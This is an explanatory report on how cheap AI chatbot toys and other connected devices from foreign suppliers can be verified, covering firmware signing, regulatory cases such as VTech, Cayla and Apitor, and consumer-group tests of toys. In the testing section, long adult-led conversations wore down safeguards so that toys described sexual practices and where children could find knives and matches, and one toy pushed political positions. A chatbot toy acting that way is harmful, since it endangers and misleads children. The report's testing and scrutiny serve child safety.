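# Verifying the Behaviour of Cheap AI-Enabled Consumer Devices from Foreign Suppliers

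## What is inside a cheap AI device, and what there is to check

An AI-enabled consumer device is a household product, such as a toy, camera, robot vacuum or phone, that uses an AI model to interpret sensor data or respond to people. Most have a microphone or camera and an internet connection, and most run software that the maker can replace long after the sale. TechRepublic's *AI Toys Reach Children Before Privacy and Safety Rules Catch Up* (2026) cites an estimate of 22 million AI toys sold worldwide in 2025. Mortimer's *UK Government, Amazon and eBay Investigate AI Chatbot Toy Bunny* (2026) reported at least 28 chatbot toys on sale in Britain with no evidence of safety testing. Many of these products come from companies outside the buyer's country.

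Verifying such a device means finding out what it does without relying on the seller's word. Consumer groups, regulators, security researchers and owners have all tried. How much they can learn depends on how the device works and who controls each part of it.

### A question's route through a talking bear

A hypothetical talking bear sells for about 40 dollars on an online marketplace, under a brand name the buyer has never seen. A child squeezes the bear's paw and asks why the moon follows the car.

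The microphone in the bear's chest turns sound into a digital signal. The designer chooses when it does this, and real toys differ. For *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, a report from the American consumer group U.S. PIRG Education Fund, Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) bought four AI toys and got three to work. One recorded only while a child held down a button. Another waited for a wake word, as a smart speaker does, and kept recording for ten seconds after the speech stopped. The third listened all the time, which the testers discovered when it joined a nearby conversation.

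The signal then reaches a small chip with far too little computing power to run a chatbot, so chip makers publish software that connects the chip to a server. One example is the *Xiaozhi Chat Example*, starter code from Espressif, a Chinese company whose chips are used in many cheap gadgets. With this code, the chip recognises a wake word by itself and then streams the speech to a server. There, one program converts the speech to text, a large language model writes a reply, and another program turns the reply into audio for the bear's speaker. The server in the example belongs to a separate service, Xiaozhi, which offers Chinese models such as Qwen and DeepSeek.

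The chip is controlled by firmware, the software stored in a device that runs its hardware. The maker can usually replace it remotely. The company whose name is on the box may have written none of it. A contract manufacturer, a factory that builds goods to order for other firms, may have adapted the chip maker's code and sold the finished electronics to several brands, each of which chose its own exterior.

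To connect the bear to the home Wi-Fi, the parent installs a phone app, which may come from yet another company. *AI Teddy Bears*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a 70-dollar bear called Witpaw that worked through a general smart-home app from China. The app showed the bear's chat history, summaries of past chats and a structured memory. Apps also often contain SDKs (software development kits), which are ready-made code from other companies and may collect data for them. A parent sees only the permissions the app requests. *Experts warns AI toy apps for kids are tracking users* (Amir, 2026) reports that the news site Cybernews checked ten toy and robot-companion apps, and all of them asked for permissions that Android classes as dangerous, such as precise location.

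The bear's speech meanwhile goes to the maker's server. Curio, a Silicon Valley toy company, says its toys encrypt the audio and send it over Wi-Fi to its servers, which process it and return the model's reply. The company says it deletes the audio after transcription and the transcripts after 90 days. The server can add a good deal to the child's question before a model receives it. The security researcher Joseph Thacker examined a toy from the company Bondu and concluded that its server was giving the model the child's profile and earlier conversations as context (*Hacking An AI Children's Toy*, 2026).

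The reply usually comes from a cloud model, an AI model that runs on a remote server to which the device sends speech, text or images. Bondu used two, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini. A brand, a factory, a chip maker, an app maker and a model provider may therefore each control part of the imagined 40-dollar bear, and any of them can change its own part without asking the others' customers. The chain can be longer in a real product. Securelist's *An educational robot security research*, by researchers at the Russian security company Kaspersky, lists components from six chip companies on the boards of a child's robot. The settings that the maker's server sent to the robot also contained access keys for outside cloud services, one of which carried the video calls between parent and child.

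Some devices do part or all of this work themselves, using an on-device model, which is an AI model that runs on the device's own chip. Miko, which makes a robot with face recognition, told NPR that the robot processes all visual data locally and never sends it to the cloud (*Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn*, 2025). The open-source project *OpenToys* puts an Espressif chip in the toy and runs the speech and language models on the family's own Apple computer, on the same Wi-Fi network. *The Easy Way to Build Interactive AI Toys for Your Kids* highlights the advantage that the owner picks the model and it does not change without the owner's knowledge. However, the computer costs many times as much as the toy.

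A device that runs its AI model locally may still send data elsewhere. *OpenJarvis* (2026) describes a personal assistant whose model, memory and records stay on the user's machine. Its tools may still contact outside services when a task requires it, and an optional learning feature sends cleaned-up records to a cloud model. A label such as "on-device" therefore refers to where the model runs, and a buyer would have to ask separately what else the device transmits.

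### What a check can try to answer

An examiner can record the bear's network traffic to see which servers it contacts, though encryption may hide the contents, and the examiner cannot see what the maker's server passes on to other companies. Data exfiltration means sending data out of a device without the user's knowledge or agreement, so an examiner cannot establish it from traffic alone without finding out what the user knew. Thacker thought that Bondu's privacy policy disclosed what the toy collected, but doubted that most parents had read it.

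Another question is what the device can do, including things it is not currently doing. A week of recorded traffic from the bear would not reveal a function that stayed off all week. Two further questions are whether the answers will still hold after the next update and who vouches for them.

Claims about these devices are hard to check because most of the available assurances come from the companies under examination or from parties who checked something narrower. Bondu advertised two certifications on its website while strangers could access its internal console. The packaging of an Alilo toy named ChatGPT as its model, but OpenAI told reporters that it had no direct relationship with Alilo and had seen no traffic from Alilo's domain, according to Ars Technica's *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. Curio's privacy policy once listed OpenAI and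 Perplexity among the companies that might receive children's information but later dropped both, and Senator Blackburn's office wrote to Curio to ask why. Researchers have proposed that devices supply evidence themselves through remote attestation, in which a device sends a signed measurement of its software to someone who compares it with an expected value.

### Vulnerability, hidden capability, backdoor

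Public discussion of foreign devices often runs together findings that call for different responses.

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an outsider misuse a device, whether or not anyone put it there on purpose. In January 2026, for example, Thacker and a fellow researcher found that anyone with a Google account could log in to Bondu's staff console. It held children's names and birth dates, details of their families and transcripts of their conversations with the toy. OECD's *AI Toy Company Exposes 50,000 Children's Chat Logs Due to Security Flaw* (2026) puts the number of transcripts at more than 50,000. The console could also be used to update the toys' firmware. Bondu took it offline ten minutes after its chief executive received the full report, fixed the remaining flaws by the next day, and found no sign in its logs that anyone but the researchers had got in this way.

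A hidden capability is a function that a device's buyer was not told about, whether or not it is in use. The robot Kaspersky studied had a debugging function, which developers use to inspect and alter a device's software. This one had the highest level of access. A setting kept it switched off, and the maker's server sent that setting each time the robot connected. Debugging functions are common in Android devices, and Securelist did not suggest that the maker had any use for this one in customers' homes, but a parent would not have known it was there.

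A backdoor is a hidden way into a device that someone built in on purpose, or a behaviour planted in an AI model that a particular input triggers. For example, the imagined bear's factory could build in a secret password that lets the factory switch on the microphone at will. Similarly, some real television boxes sold cheaply have reached buyers with malware already installed.

A backdoor differs from an ordinary vulnerability in being intentional, and technical examination is a poor way to establish intent. If a Bondu employee had left the console open on purpose, it would have looked the same to Thacker. To judge intent, investigators have to rely on circumstantial evidence, such as how the company reacts, whether someone tried to hide the opening, and whether an innocent explanation fits the code. Careful reports of a single flaw in a foreign device therefore usually call it a vulnerability,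 without claiming that it was deliberate.

### What a signed update guarantees

A firmware update replaces the software in a device, normally over the internet, and a well-designed device accepts one only if it carries the maker's digital signature. A signature does not show that the update is safe, though people sometimes assume it does.

The maker first runs the new firmware file $F$ through a hash function $H$, which reduces a file of any size to a short fingerprint; nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same fingerprint. The maker then combines the fingerprint with a private key that only the maker holds. In RSA, a widely used scheme, and leaving out some padding, the signature is

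$$s = H(F)^d \bmod N,$$

where $d$ is the private key and $N$ is a very large public number. The device computes the fingerprint of the file it has received, raises $s$ to a public power $e$, and checks that

$$s^e \bmod N = H(F).$$

If someone has altered a single character of the file, the two sides disagree and the device refuses the update.

The device must also confirm that the public key belongs to the maker. Espressif's *Secure Boot V2* describes how one inexpensive chip does this. Each firmware file comes with its signature and the public key, and the chip compares a digest of that key with one that the manufacturer has burned into permanent memory. It checks the signature at every start and every update, and falls back to another correctly signed version if the check fails. The manufacturer must enable these protections. The update files for the robot Kaspersky tested were unsigned,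 so an attacker who took over the update server could in theory have run commands on every robot. The maker fixed the faults that Kaspersky reported in August 2023, about five months after the report.

A valid signature proves that the holder of the private key approved the file and that nobody has altered it since. It does not show what the file does. If the maker adds a tracking function, by choice or under compulsion, the signature will still be valid and the bear will install it. Enforcing signatures also makes independent verification somewhat harder, because it stops the owner from installing software that somebody else has inspected.

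*IoT Firmware Update Architecture* (Moran et al., 2021), a document from the body that develops the internet's technical standards, treats changing a device's settings and adding new functions as normal uses of updates, alongside repairs. On small connected devices, updates commonly install without involving the user.

### One unit on one day

A test of the bear therefore describes one unit, with the firmware, app, server settings and cloud model it had that day. Kaspersky's researchers saw a robot's behaviour change during their own study. When they first switched it on, it sent the child's name and age without encryption. After they allowed it to update, it sent the same requests encrypted, so a report written on the first day would have been out of date within hours.

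Two units of the same product can also differ. The server in that study sent each robot settings matched to its serial identifier, so the design would have allowed a maker to treat one robot differently from another. Hardware changes too, often under the same product name. Curio, for example, says the electronics inside its toys come in a white or a black box depending on the generation.

The cloud model can change without any update to the bear. When Murray and colleagues tested FoloToy's bear Kumma, it used OpenAI's GPT-4o by default, and its owner could choose other models on a web page. OpenAI suspended FoloToy after the test results came out. Futurism reported that Kumma was back on sale less than two weeks later, with GPT-5 models. In NBC News coverage quoted in *AI toys for kids* (2025), FoloToy's chief executive said that the company's toys ran partly on GPT-5, while an OpenAI spokesperson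 said that FoloToy was still banned. These accounts are hard to reconcile, and the bear's owner has no way to check which is right. Even with the model fixed, the bear's replies vary from one conversation to the next, and Murray and colleagues called the answers they printed "simply a sample".

### When the supplier is abroad

All of this would also be true of a bear from a local company, but a foreign supplier adds legal difficulties.

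A court can order a domestic company to produce its records, and a regulator can fine it. Those powers are much weaker against a seller with no staff or property in the country, and they depend on knowing who the seller is. The website of Witpaw's maker named none of the company's founders. Kumma ships from China, according to Murray and colleagues, while TechRepublic describes it as linked to Singapore. Recalls of dangerous toys also rely heavily on cooperation. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission has no automatic authority to order one, so nearly all are voluntary, and when a company declines, the commission can publish a warning.

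The supplier's own government may also be able to demand the data. In a November 2025 letter, Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on the US House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, warned that Chinese AI toys collect children's voices and store their conversations using cloud systems that may fall under Chinese requirements to hand over data on demand (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2025). His example was BubblePal, a toy that runs on DeepSeek's model. China's National Intelligence Law does oblige organisations to assist state intelligence work. Krishnamoorthi cited no instance in which the authorities had demanded a toy maker's data, though such a demand would probably stay secret. American law also allows secret orders to American companies, so a European buyer has a similar concern about a toy that relies on OpenAI. The imagined bear's brand, server and model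 may each be subject to a different country's laws.

A government that can order a company to hand over stored data may also be able to order it to sign a firmware update, and inspecting the bear beforehand would not reveal that.

Domestic products have shown the same faults. In 2016 the American company Mattel acknowledged a vulnerability in its Wi-Fi-connected Fisher-Price Smart Toy Bear. It told Fortune (2016) that it had fixed the problem and had no reason to believe that an unauthorised person had obtained customer information. In 2015 Mattel had launched Hello Barbie, a doll that sent children's speech over Wi-Fi to company servers and chose its replies from thousands of scripted lines. Mattel later withdrew the doll after a public backlash over hacking and privacy.

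## Connected toys before the regulators, 2015 to 2025

The first American enforcement case about internet-connected toys followed a breach at VTech, a Hong Kong maker of learning tablets and other children's electronics. In November 2015 a journalist told the company that a hacker had entered its network and reached customers' personal information. Kid Connect, an app on some VTech devices, let children exchange messages, photographs and voice recordings with other children and with adults. By that month about 2.25 million parents had created accounts for nearly 3 million children, about 638,000 of whom used Kid Connect. These figures come from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2018), which enforces consumer protection law and settled with VTech in January 2018.

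### VTech and the law on children's data

The FTC relied mainly on COPPA, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998, and on a rule it wrote under the Act. The rule took effect in 2000. COPPA covers commercial websites and online services, including apps and connected devices, that collect personal information from children under 13, if the service is directed to children or the company knows it is collecting their data. Companies must explain clearly what information they collect, notify parents directly, and obtain "verifiable parental consent" before collecting it, which means making reasonably certain that the person agreeing is the child's parent. They must also keep the information reasonably secure. An older law, the FTC Act, prohibits deceptive practices, and the FTC uses it against companies that break promises in their privacy policies.

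Much of the evidence against VTech came from the company's own documents. According to the law firm WilmerHale's account of the complaint, VTech's privacy policy described its online services as meant for adults, but the company generally marketed the devices for ages three to nine and had collected the children's birth dates. The policy also promised that in most cases VTech would encrypt personal information sent to the company, but the FTC alleged that it encrypted none of what families submitted in transit. The FTC also alleged that the hacker entered through a test system and moved from there to the live one, and that VTech had nothing in place to alert it to an intruder. VTech had encrypted some of the stored data, but according to the allegations, the hacker also reached the database that held the keys.

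VTech maintained that it had notified parents and that the charges rested on technical provisions of the law. It paid 650,000 dollars, about one dollar for each child's Kid Connect account. At the time, the FTC could seek up to 40,654 dollars per violation. VTech also agreed to run a data security programme, with an independent audit every other year for 20 years. Canada's privacy commissioner, who had exchanged information with the FTC, published separate findings but asked for no further agreement because VTech was already bound by the American one. Hong Kong's commissioner had opened its own check in late 2015.

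The audits are an unusually long follow-up, and someone outside the company carries them out. But they cover VTech's security programme, so a parent who owns one of the tablets learns little from them about that tablet.

### A doll that worked as a headset

My Friend Cayla was a doll with a microphone and a speaker that connected to a phone app. The app sent a child's questions to the speech recognition company Nuance Communications and looked up answers on websites such as Wikipedia. Security researchers criticised the doll well before any authority did. The security company Sophos reported that one of them, Ken Munro, said any nearby device could connect to it over Bluetooth. Norwegian shops were still promoting Cayla in their Christmas catalogues in 2016, at about 70 dollars.

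In December 2016 the Norwegian Consumer Council published *#Toyfail* (2016), which examined two Genesis toys, Cayla and the robot i-Que, and Mattel's Hello Barbie. Staff compared each toy's terms and privacy policy with criteria drawn from European data protection and consumer contract law, and graded each point green, yellow or red. They took the terms at face value even where technical tests suggested otherwise, because consumers have only the terms to rely on.

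The council hired the consultancy Bouvet to do the technical tests, reported in *Investigation of privacy and security issues with smart toys* (2016). Testers used each toy normally and monitored what it sent over the internet. They passed the phone's traffic through their own computer, where they could decrypt most of it. When somebody spoke to Cayla, the app sent data to an address in Burlington, Massachusetts, where Nuance has its main offices, and the amount of data was consistent with sound recordings. This happened on both Apple and Android devices, although the user agreement named Google and Ivona as the companies that would store Android users' questions. The agreement also allowed the app to collect names from the phone's address book, but the testers did not see it do this. They warned that the apps might send more than a short test could reveal, and they had no access to the companies'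 servers.

The testers learned less about Hello Barbie's traffic. The doll connected to Wi-Fi by itself and its encryption was good, and they could not configure it, as they had configured the phones, to let them read its messages. They inferred that it was uploading recordings by comparing the times of its transmissions with the times when recordings appeared in the parent's online account. They could open the doll, however, and found that its microphone was wired to a button, so it could record only while somebody held the button down. Parents probably cared most about whether it could record at other times.

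The most serious finding about Cayla and i-Que, which required no decryption, was that the toys behaved like ordinary hands-free headsets and accepted a connection from any phone within about ten metres, without a code or a button press. A stranger outside the house could sometimes listen to the room or speak through the toy. This is a vulnerability in this report's terms, and Bouvet suggested a cheap repair, which was to require someone to press a button on the toy before a new phone could connect. The council also found that the makers had programmed both toys with phrases endorsing commercial products. Few parents would have known about these phrases, so they are a mild example of a hidden capability.

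The Norwegian Consumer Council sent its *Complaint regarding user agreements and privacy policies for internet-connected toys* (2016) to Norway's data protection authority and consumer ombudsman on 6 December. Campaigners in other countries also took up the findings, and the same doll fell under very different laws from one country to the next.

### Germany bans the doll, France sends a notice

Germany acted first. On 17 February 2017 the Bundesnetzagentur (2017), the federal telecommunications regulator, announced that it had banned the Cayla doll as a concealed surveillance device. Stefan Hessel, a legal researcher at Saarland University, had argued that the doll fell under section 90 of the German Telecommunications Act. To fall under that section, an object must pass itself off as something else or look like an everyday article, and for that reason, or because of how it works, it must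 be particularly suitable for secretly intercepting private speech or taking pictures.

The agency therefore had to establish what the doll was and what it could do, but it did not need to show that anyone had spied on a child. Its main objection was that a toy could record a child, or other people in the room, and transmit what they said without the parents' knowledge. News coverage concentrated on hacking, and the agency treated the unprotected Bluetooth link as an additional danger. Fitting Bouvet's button would have kept strangers out but left a microphone hidden in the doll. Cayla's necklace lit up when the microphone was on, but this evidently did not satisfy the agency.

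The agency worked with distributors to take the dolls off the market. It did not ask them for buyers' names, planned no proceedings against parents, and assumed that parents would make the dolls safe themselves. *Germany bans talking doll Cayla, citing security risk* (Reuters, 2017) and *Regulator tells parents to destroy 'spy' doll* (Conradis, 2017) reported more bluntly that parents should destroy them. Nobody seems to have checked how many did. The European consumer federation BEUC called on other EU countries to copy the ban and said that EU product laws needed to catch up (*German regulator bans spying doll Cayla*). Those laws have since begun to do so.

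The French data protection authority, the CNIL, took longer and asked more of the manufacturer. After a tip from a consumer association, it inspected the toys' online services in January and November 2017 and sent a questionnaire to Genesis in Hong Kong. Knowing where to write to the company was not straightforward, because the Norwegian council had described Genesis as based in Los Angeles and Reuters called it American.

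The CNIL found the same security failures as the earlier testers, and also found that the toys and apps collected a good deal of personal information about children, their families and their friends. Privacy International's *French DPA demands security fixes to connected toys* describes the two breaches of French law that the CNIL identified. Poor security violated users' privacy, and the company failed to tell users how it handled their data. In December 2017 the CNIL published a formal notice giving Genesis two months to comply. The law firm CMS explained in *The over-connected doll, a Toy Story gone awry* (2018) that a formal notice carries no penalty if the company complies in time.

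Genesis then told the CNIL that several of the problems were solved, and the CNIL ran further tests of its own to verify this, according to the privacy professionals' association IAPP. The CNIL concluded that the toys no longer processed data within the scope of the French law, which suggests that the company had at least partly dealt with the problem by ending the data collection. The CNIL's *Rapport d'activité 2018* dates the closure of the case to 20 July 2018. Two months later CMS still thought the procedure was open, so the closure seems to have received less attention than the accusation.

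In the United States, advocacy groups complained to the FTC about both Genesis and Nuance in December 2016. The Consumer Federation of America (2017) reported that a year later they were still asking it to act. By then, Target and Toys R Us had stopped selling the toys. Walmart promised to do the same, but its website listed them until U.S. PIRG drew attention to Cayla in the 2017 edition of *Trouble in Toyland*, the annual survey that would later test AI toys. Amazon did nothing, despite repeated requests. *FTC Finally Takes Action on Connected Toys*, written by the privacy group EPIC after the VTech settlement, describes that case as the commission's long-delayed first step. Consumer groups are now making similar requests about chatbot toys.

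### Soft toys and watches

CloudPets were soft toys through which a child and a distant parent could send each other voice messages. In February 2017 the security researcher Troy Hunt revealed that the maker, Spiral Toys of California, had left a customer database open on the internet without a password. It contained details of more than 800,000 accounts and references to about two million voice recordings. The toys also had a Bluetooth weakness like Cayla's. *Christmas and connected toys*, an article by the privacy software company Fair&Smart, recounts how Amazon and eBay eventually withdrew them. No regulator had done so, and Amazon did not act until June 2018, over a year after the exposure. Withdrawing a toy from sale also does not fix the ones already in homes or recover recordings that strangers may have copied.

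On 17 November 2017, Germany's network agency banned the sale of children's smartwatches that let parents listen remotely to the child's surroundings. The watches were aimed mainly at children aged 5 to 12, and some parents had used them to listen to teachers during lessons. The makers advertised the function, so it was not a hidden capability in the sense used here. A privacy policy could not have fixed this, because the people with reason to complain were teachers and classmates who had not bought the watches or agreed to any terms.

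In February 2019 the European Commission's rapid alert system for dangerous products published a notice from Iceland calling for the Safe-KID-One, a children's watch sold by the German company ENOX, to be recalled from customers. The watch's app exchanged data with the company's server without encryption, and the server gave out data without authentication. An outsider could therefore obtain or alter a child's location history and phone numbers, or contact the child through the watch. The notice cited the EU's Radio Equipment Directive. ENOX objected that the test was excessive and that the German regulator had allowed the watch in 2018. Both authorities may have been right, since the German ban concerned listening functions and the Icelandic test concerned the server.

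### Apitor and the code inside the app

Apitor, a Shenzhen company, sells programmable robots for children aged 6 to 14 on Amazon and other marketplaces. Its case concerned a phone app, and the problem was in code that another company had written. The account below follows the U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2025), filed for the FTC on 2 September 2025.

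A child drives and programs the robot through a free app called Apitor Kit. On Android, the app would not connect to the robot until the user turned on location permission, and it displayed a message that Bluetooth control required this. Older versions of Android do require location permission before an app can search for Bluetooth devices, because nearby devices can reveal where a phone is. But any SDK built into an app can normally use the permissions a user grants to that app.

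Apitor's app included JPush, an SDK that app makers commonly use to send notifications. JPush is made by Jiguang, also known as Aurora Mobile, a Chinese analytics company. Once the user agreed to share location, the app began collecting the phone's precise position in the background and sending it to JPush's servers. Jiguang's privacy policy allowed it to use such data for advertising and to share it with others. Parents who allowed location access to make the robot move were therefore also sending their child's location to Jiguang, which was not named on the box, on the screen or in Apitor's privacy policy.

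The government accused Apitor only of violating COPPA by collecting children's location, or having another company collect it, without properly notifying parents and obtaining their verifiable consent. COPPA counts location as personal information if it is precise enough to identify a street and a town. In its privacy policy, Apitor promised to comply with COPPA and stated that certain personal information stayed on the app or robot and was never uploaded. The government used the promise as evidence that Apitor knew the rules.

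The complaint is specific about what the app did but more cautious about the scale, alleging that the app had "likely" transmitted the locations of thousands of children. It does not allege that Jiguang misused the data or passed it to the Chinese state. Proving either would have required evidence from inside Jiguang. The lack of parental consent was easier to prove, because investigators could install the app and see that it never asked a parent.

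Apitor settled without admitting or denying the allegations. A federal judge signed the *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2025) on 29 September. The order imposes a civil penalty of 500,000 dollars but suspends it. Both the FTC and the U.S. Department of Justice's *Stipulated Court Order Resolves Allegations that Chinese Toy Maker Apitor Technology Co* (2025) give inability to pay as the reason. The company owes nothing unless a court finds that it misstated its finances in the sworn statement it gave the FTC in June 2025. Some coverage omitted the suspension. CyberScoop's *FTC announces settlement with toy robot makers that tracked location of children*, for example, reported that Apitor had agreed to pay the sum.

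The rest of the order tells Apitor what to do and how to account for it:

- Within 60 days it had to delete personal information connected with users of the Android app, except where it had notified parents and obtained consent, and confirm this in a sworn statement.
- After one year, in September 2026, it owed the FTC a sworn report on its compliance.
- For ten years it must keep records and report changes in the company's structure.
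- The FTC may demand documents at two weeks' notice, interview willing employees, and pose as a customer without saying who it is.

The FTC's power to pose as a customer is the closest thing in the order to a test of the product. The agency can buy a robot, install the current app and examine its traffic. The obligation to obtain consent also covers future versions and any material change in how Apitor uses children's data, which a laboratory report on one version of the app could not do. However, the order does not name Jiguang or require it to show what became of the locations that reached its servers, and Apitor can swear only to what it has deleted itself. *Minor Coordinates, Major Concerns*, from the law firm Perkins Coie, advised companies that make children's products to audit the SDKs in their apps, which is sensible but leaves the checking to the maker.

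### What an authority has to prove

In Germany, the Bundesnetzagentur asked whether an object could secretly listen, which it could determine from one specimen of the doll. In the United States, the FTC asked whether a company had kept its word and obtained consent, so it had to compare documents with conduct. The FTC's evidence could also go out of date sooner than a finding that a doll contains a microphone, because a maker can quickly rewrite a privacy policy and an app update can add or remove an SDK.

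The German law and COPPA each miss things that the other catches. Apitor's robot would probably have passed the German test, because the location data came from an ordinary phone and the law concerned hidden sound and picture recording. Under COPPA, a company may sell a doll that records everything a child says if it secures the recordings, explains what it does and gets a parent's consent. That consent does not cover other people in the room. Consent can also be a poor protection if a robot will not move until the user grants a permission.

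The authorities rarely found the faults, and outsiders exposed those in VTech, Cayla and CloudPets products. Apitor may be an exception, since neither the FTC nor the Justice Department mentioned an outside tip. Regulators' powers mattered most after a fault was exposed, when regulators could compel answers or order a sale to stop. An intruder or researcher who finds an open server usually cannot make the company close it.

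Public evidence of follow-up checks is even scarcer. The CNIL did one, on an already notorious product, and reported the result. VTech's auditors and the FTC staff responsible for Apitor have the authority to keep checking, but a parent choosing a toy cannot easily learn what they have found.

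## Chatbot toys tested by consumer groups and reporters, 2025 and 2026

Consumer groups and reporters check chatbot toys by buying them, talking to them and publishing the replies. The method is cheap and needs no decryption. It also suits toys connected to a large language model, because they compose a new reply each time and nobody can read the replies beforehand, as was possible with Hello Barbie, whose lines were all scripted by writers.

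### Short questions and long conversations

Late in 2025 Murray and colleagues tested three toys for U.S. PIRG Education Fund. Kumma is a $99 teddy bear from FoloToy, a Singapore-based company. Grok, a $99 stuffed rocket from the California company Curio, is unrelated to the AI model of the same name. Miko 3 is a $199 robot on wheels from Miko, a company founded in India. The researchers set the user's age to 5 on the two toys that allowed it. They asked the toys about dangerous household objects, sex, drugs, violence and religion, and tested how they responded to attempts to end a conversation.

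Early in a conversation, all three toys mostly avoided questions about sex and drugs or suggested asking an adult. Answers about dangerous objects were less safe. Kumma's replies explained where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags, and Miko 3's explained where to find matches and plastic bags.

The researchers then talked to the toys for between ten minutes and an hour. Kumma's safeguards failed, and it described sexual practices in detail, including some the researchers had not mentioned. A short test made up of separate questions would have missed its worst replies. Grok's safeguards mostly held. Miko 3 carried almost nothing over from one prompt to the next, which made it less engaging but left little room for conversations to drift. OpenAI, whose GPT-4o model ran Kumma, had acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long exchanges.

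The testers were adults trying to find the toy's limits, and Murray and colleagues acknowledged that a child was unlikely to ask the same questions in the same way. Their transcripts show what Kumma could say, but not how often a five-year-old would hear it.

Some of their other tests needed less interpretation, because a single trial is enough to show that a control does not do what a buyer would expect. Miko advertised screen-time limits for parents who paid for a subscription. The researchers set a 30-minute limit, but the robot kept going past it because the setting applied only to a children's section of the phone app. The app also reported 19 minutes of use in a week when they had used the robot for more than an hour.

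OpenAI referred the researchers to its usage policies, which require companies that build on its models to keep minors safe, and confirmed that it does not allow users under 13. FoloToy's chief executive, Larry Wang, told CNN that the company had withdrawn Kumma and its other AI toys and was conducting an internal safety audit (*Sales of AI-enabled teddy bear suspended*).

### What 300 clean conversations would prove

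The American nonprofit Common Sense Media, which reviews media and technology for families, tested Miko 3, Bondu's toy and Grem, another Curio product, for its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026). Using accounts with stated ages from 6 to 13, it combined set questions with free play and rated 27 percent of the toys' outputs as unsuitable for children. These outputs included risky advice and material about self-harm and drugs.

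Common Sense Media also polled parents. Among those whose children used AI toys, only 4 percent said that a toy had said something inappropriate, while 33 percent were unsure. The organisation concluded that the actual rate was much higher. Parents probably do miss a good deal, but the poll measured a share of families, while the tests measured a share of replies, many of them to questions that testers chose because they were sensitive. Neither figure measures how often a toy responds inappropriately in ordinary play.

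A tester could try to measure that directly. Suppose she holds 300 conversations of the kind a child might have, and finds nothing wrong in any of them. Let $p$ be the chance that a single conversation goes wrong, and assume that the conversations do not affect one another. The chance that all 300 go well is

$$(1-p)^{300}.$$

If $p$ is 1 percent, this comes to about 0.049, so a toy that fails in one conversation out of a hundred would pass the whole test about one time in twenty. Toys with higher failure rates would pass less often, so the tester can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 percent. She cannot say that it is zero, since a toy with a rate of half a percent would pass more than a fifth of the time. For any reasonably large number $n$ of conversations without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is roughly $3/n$.

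A one percent failure rate matters for a toy because a child who talks to it three times a day has about 1,100 conversations a year, and about 11 of them would go wrong. Lowering the limit to one in a thousand takes about 3,000 conversations without a failure, or 500 hours at ten minutes each. A maker can automate this by sending text straight to its own server, but an outsider who has only the toy must speak to it or play recordings to it in real time.

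The limit also applies only to conversations like the ones in the test. Three hundred short chats about animals would not show how Kumma behaves 40 minutes into a conversation. Someone also has to decide what counts as a bad answer, which is difficult.

Advertising for the Contixo AI Pixie-Paw, a plush cat, promised "safe roleplay" for children as young as three. *AI-Powered “Safe Roleplay” Plushie for Kids Pulled From Shelves* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that when NBC News tested the cat in November 2026, its replies described mass killings and rape during the Rohingya genocide in Myanmar, and the Soviet massacre of Polish prisoners in the Second World War. Much of this would be acceptable in a history lesson for teenagers, but it counts as a failure here because of the listener's age. A rating scheme that checked only for false or obscene statements might have passed some of it. Walmart,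 Target and Macy's agreed to take the cat off their websites after NBC contacted them.

### Political answers from a plush toy

Tests can reveal problems only in the topics they cover. NBC News bought five toys in December 2025, and its reporters asked them about politics as well as sex and knives. One was Miiloo, a plush toy from the Chinese company Miriat. A Santa Clara University review of the coverage noted that Miiloo was among the top inexpensive results for "AI toy for kids" on Amazon. NBC found that Miiloo's answers at times suggested it was programmed to reflect the values of the Chinese Communist Party. When asked whether Taiwan was a country, it insisted that Taiwan was part of China.

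Nothing in the listing would have led a parent who bought Miiloo for a three-year-old to expect this. The test showed that the toy behaved this way but could not identify the cause. Chinese rules require public chatbots to respect the state's political positions, so a Chinese developer may have trained the underlying model to answer this way for users at home, and Miriat may simply have rented it. Miriat could also have instructed the model to give these answers, or a filter on its server could have replaced the model's answer. The toy would sound the same in all three cases, and only an instruction from Miriat would mean that the company had chosen the message.

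The reported behaviour occurred "at times", so a tester who asked about Taiwan only once might have received an ordinary reply and moved on. A backdoor in the model would be even harder to find by asking questions.

### The same bear with another model

Even a thorough test of Kumma in early November 2025 would soon have been out of date. A setting on FoloToy's server determines which company's model writes the bear's replies, and changing it switches every bear to a different model. The firmware stays the same, so comparing copies made before and after the change would show no difference. FoloToy can also change the instructions its server sends to the model, or the filter that screens the replies. The model's provider can alter the model too, sometimes without changing its name.

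Murray and colleagues used FoloToy's web page to switch Kumma to a model from the French company Mistral. When they asked how to light a match, Kumma gave an especially detailed answer.

OpenAI suspended FoloToy, but the company's Kumma bear quickly returned to sale. U.S. PIRG Education Fund then tested the bear again for its 2026 survey of seven chatbot toys. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) reports that this time Kumma cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones.

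That is a real improvement, and it probably owes something to the publicity. But the testers could hear only the toy's answers, so they couldn't tell whether the improvement came from a better model, stricter instructions or a new filter. FoloToy made its changes quietly and could undo them the same way.

The Smart AI Bunny from the Chinese company Alilo gave sexually explicit answers in two of the group's tests, a year apart. At the time of the first test, in December 2025, Futurism found it on Amazon for 84.99 dollars as a toy for children aged three and up. Alilo told NBC News that it was carrying out "a rigorous and detailed review and verification process". In the second test, the bunny also gave directions to batteries, bleach and knives. "Whatever fix Alilo put in place has proven insufficient," the group wrote.

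Nobody outside the company seems to know for certain which model produced those answers. OpenAI denies any direct relationship with Alilo, but the packaging may still have been right to name ChatGPT, because Alilo could have reached OpenAI's models through a reseller or from a server under another name. Alilo could also have used a cheaper model and kept the better-known name on the packaging. Asking the bunny would not help, since chatbots often misidentify themselves and a maker can instruct a model to give any name. Recording the bunny's traffic would let an examiner trace it only as far as the maker's server. Other sellers make similar claims. Futurism's *No Kidding* found a listing for the Witpaw bear that described it as "built with ChatGPT".

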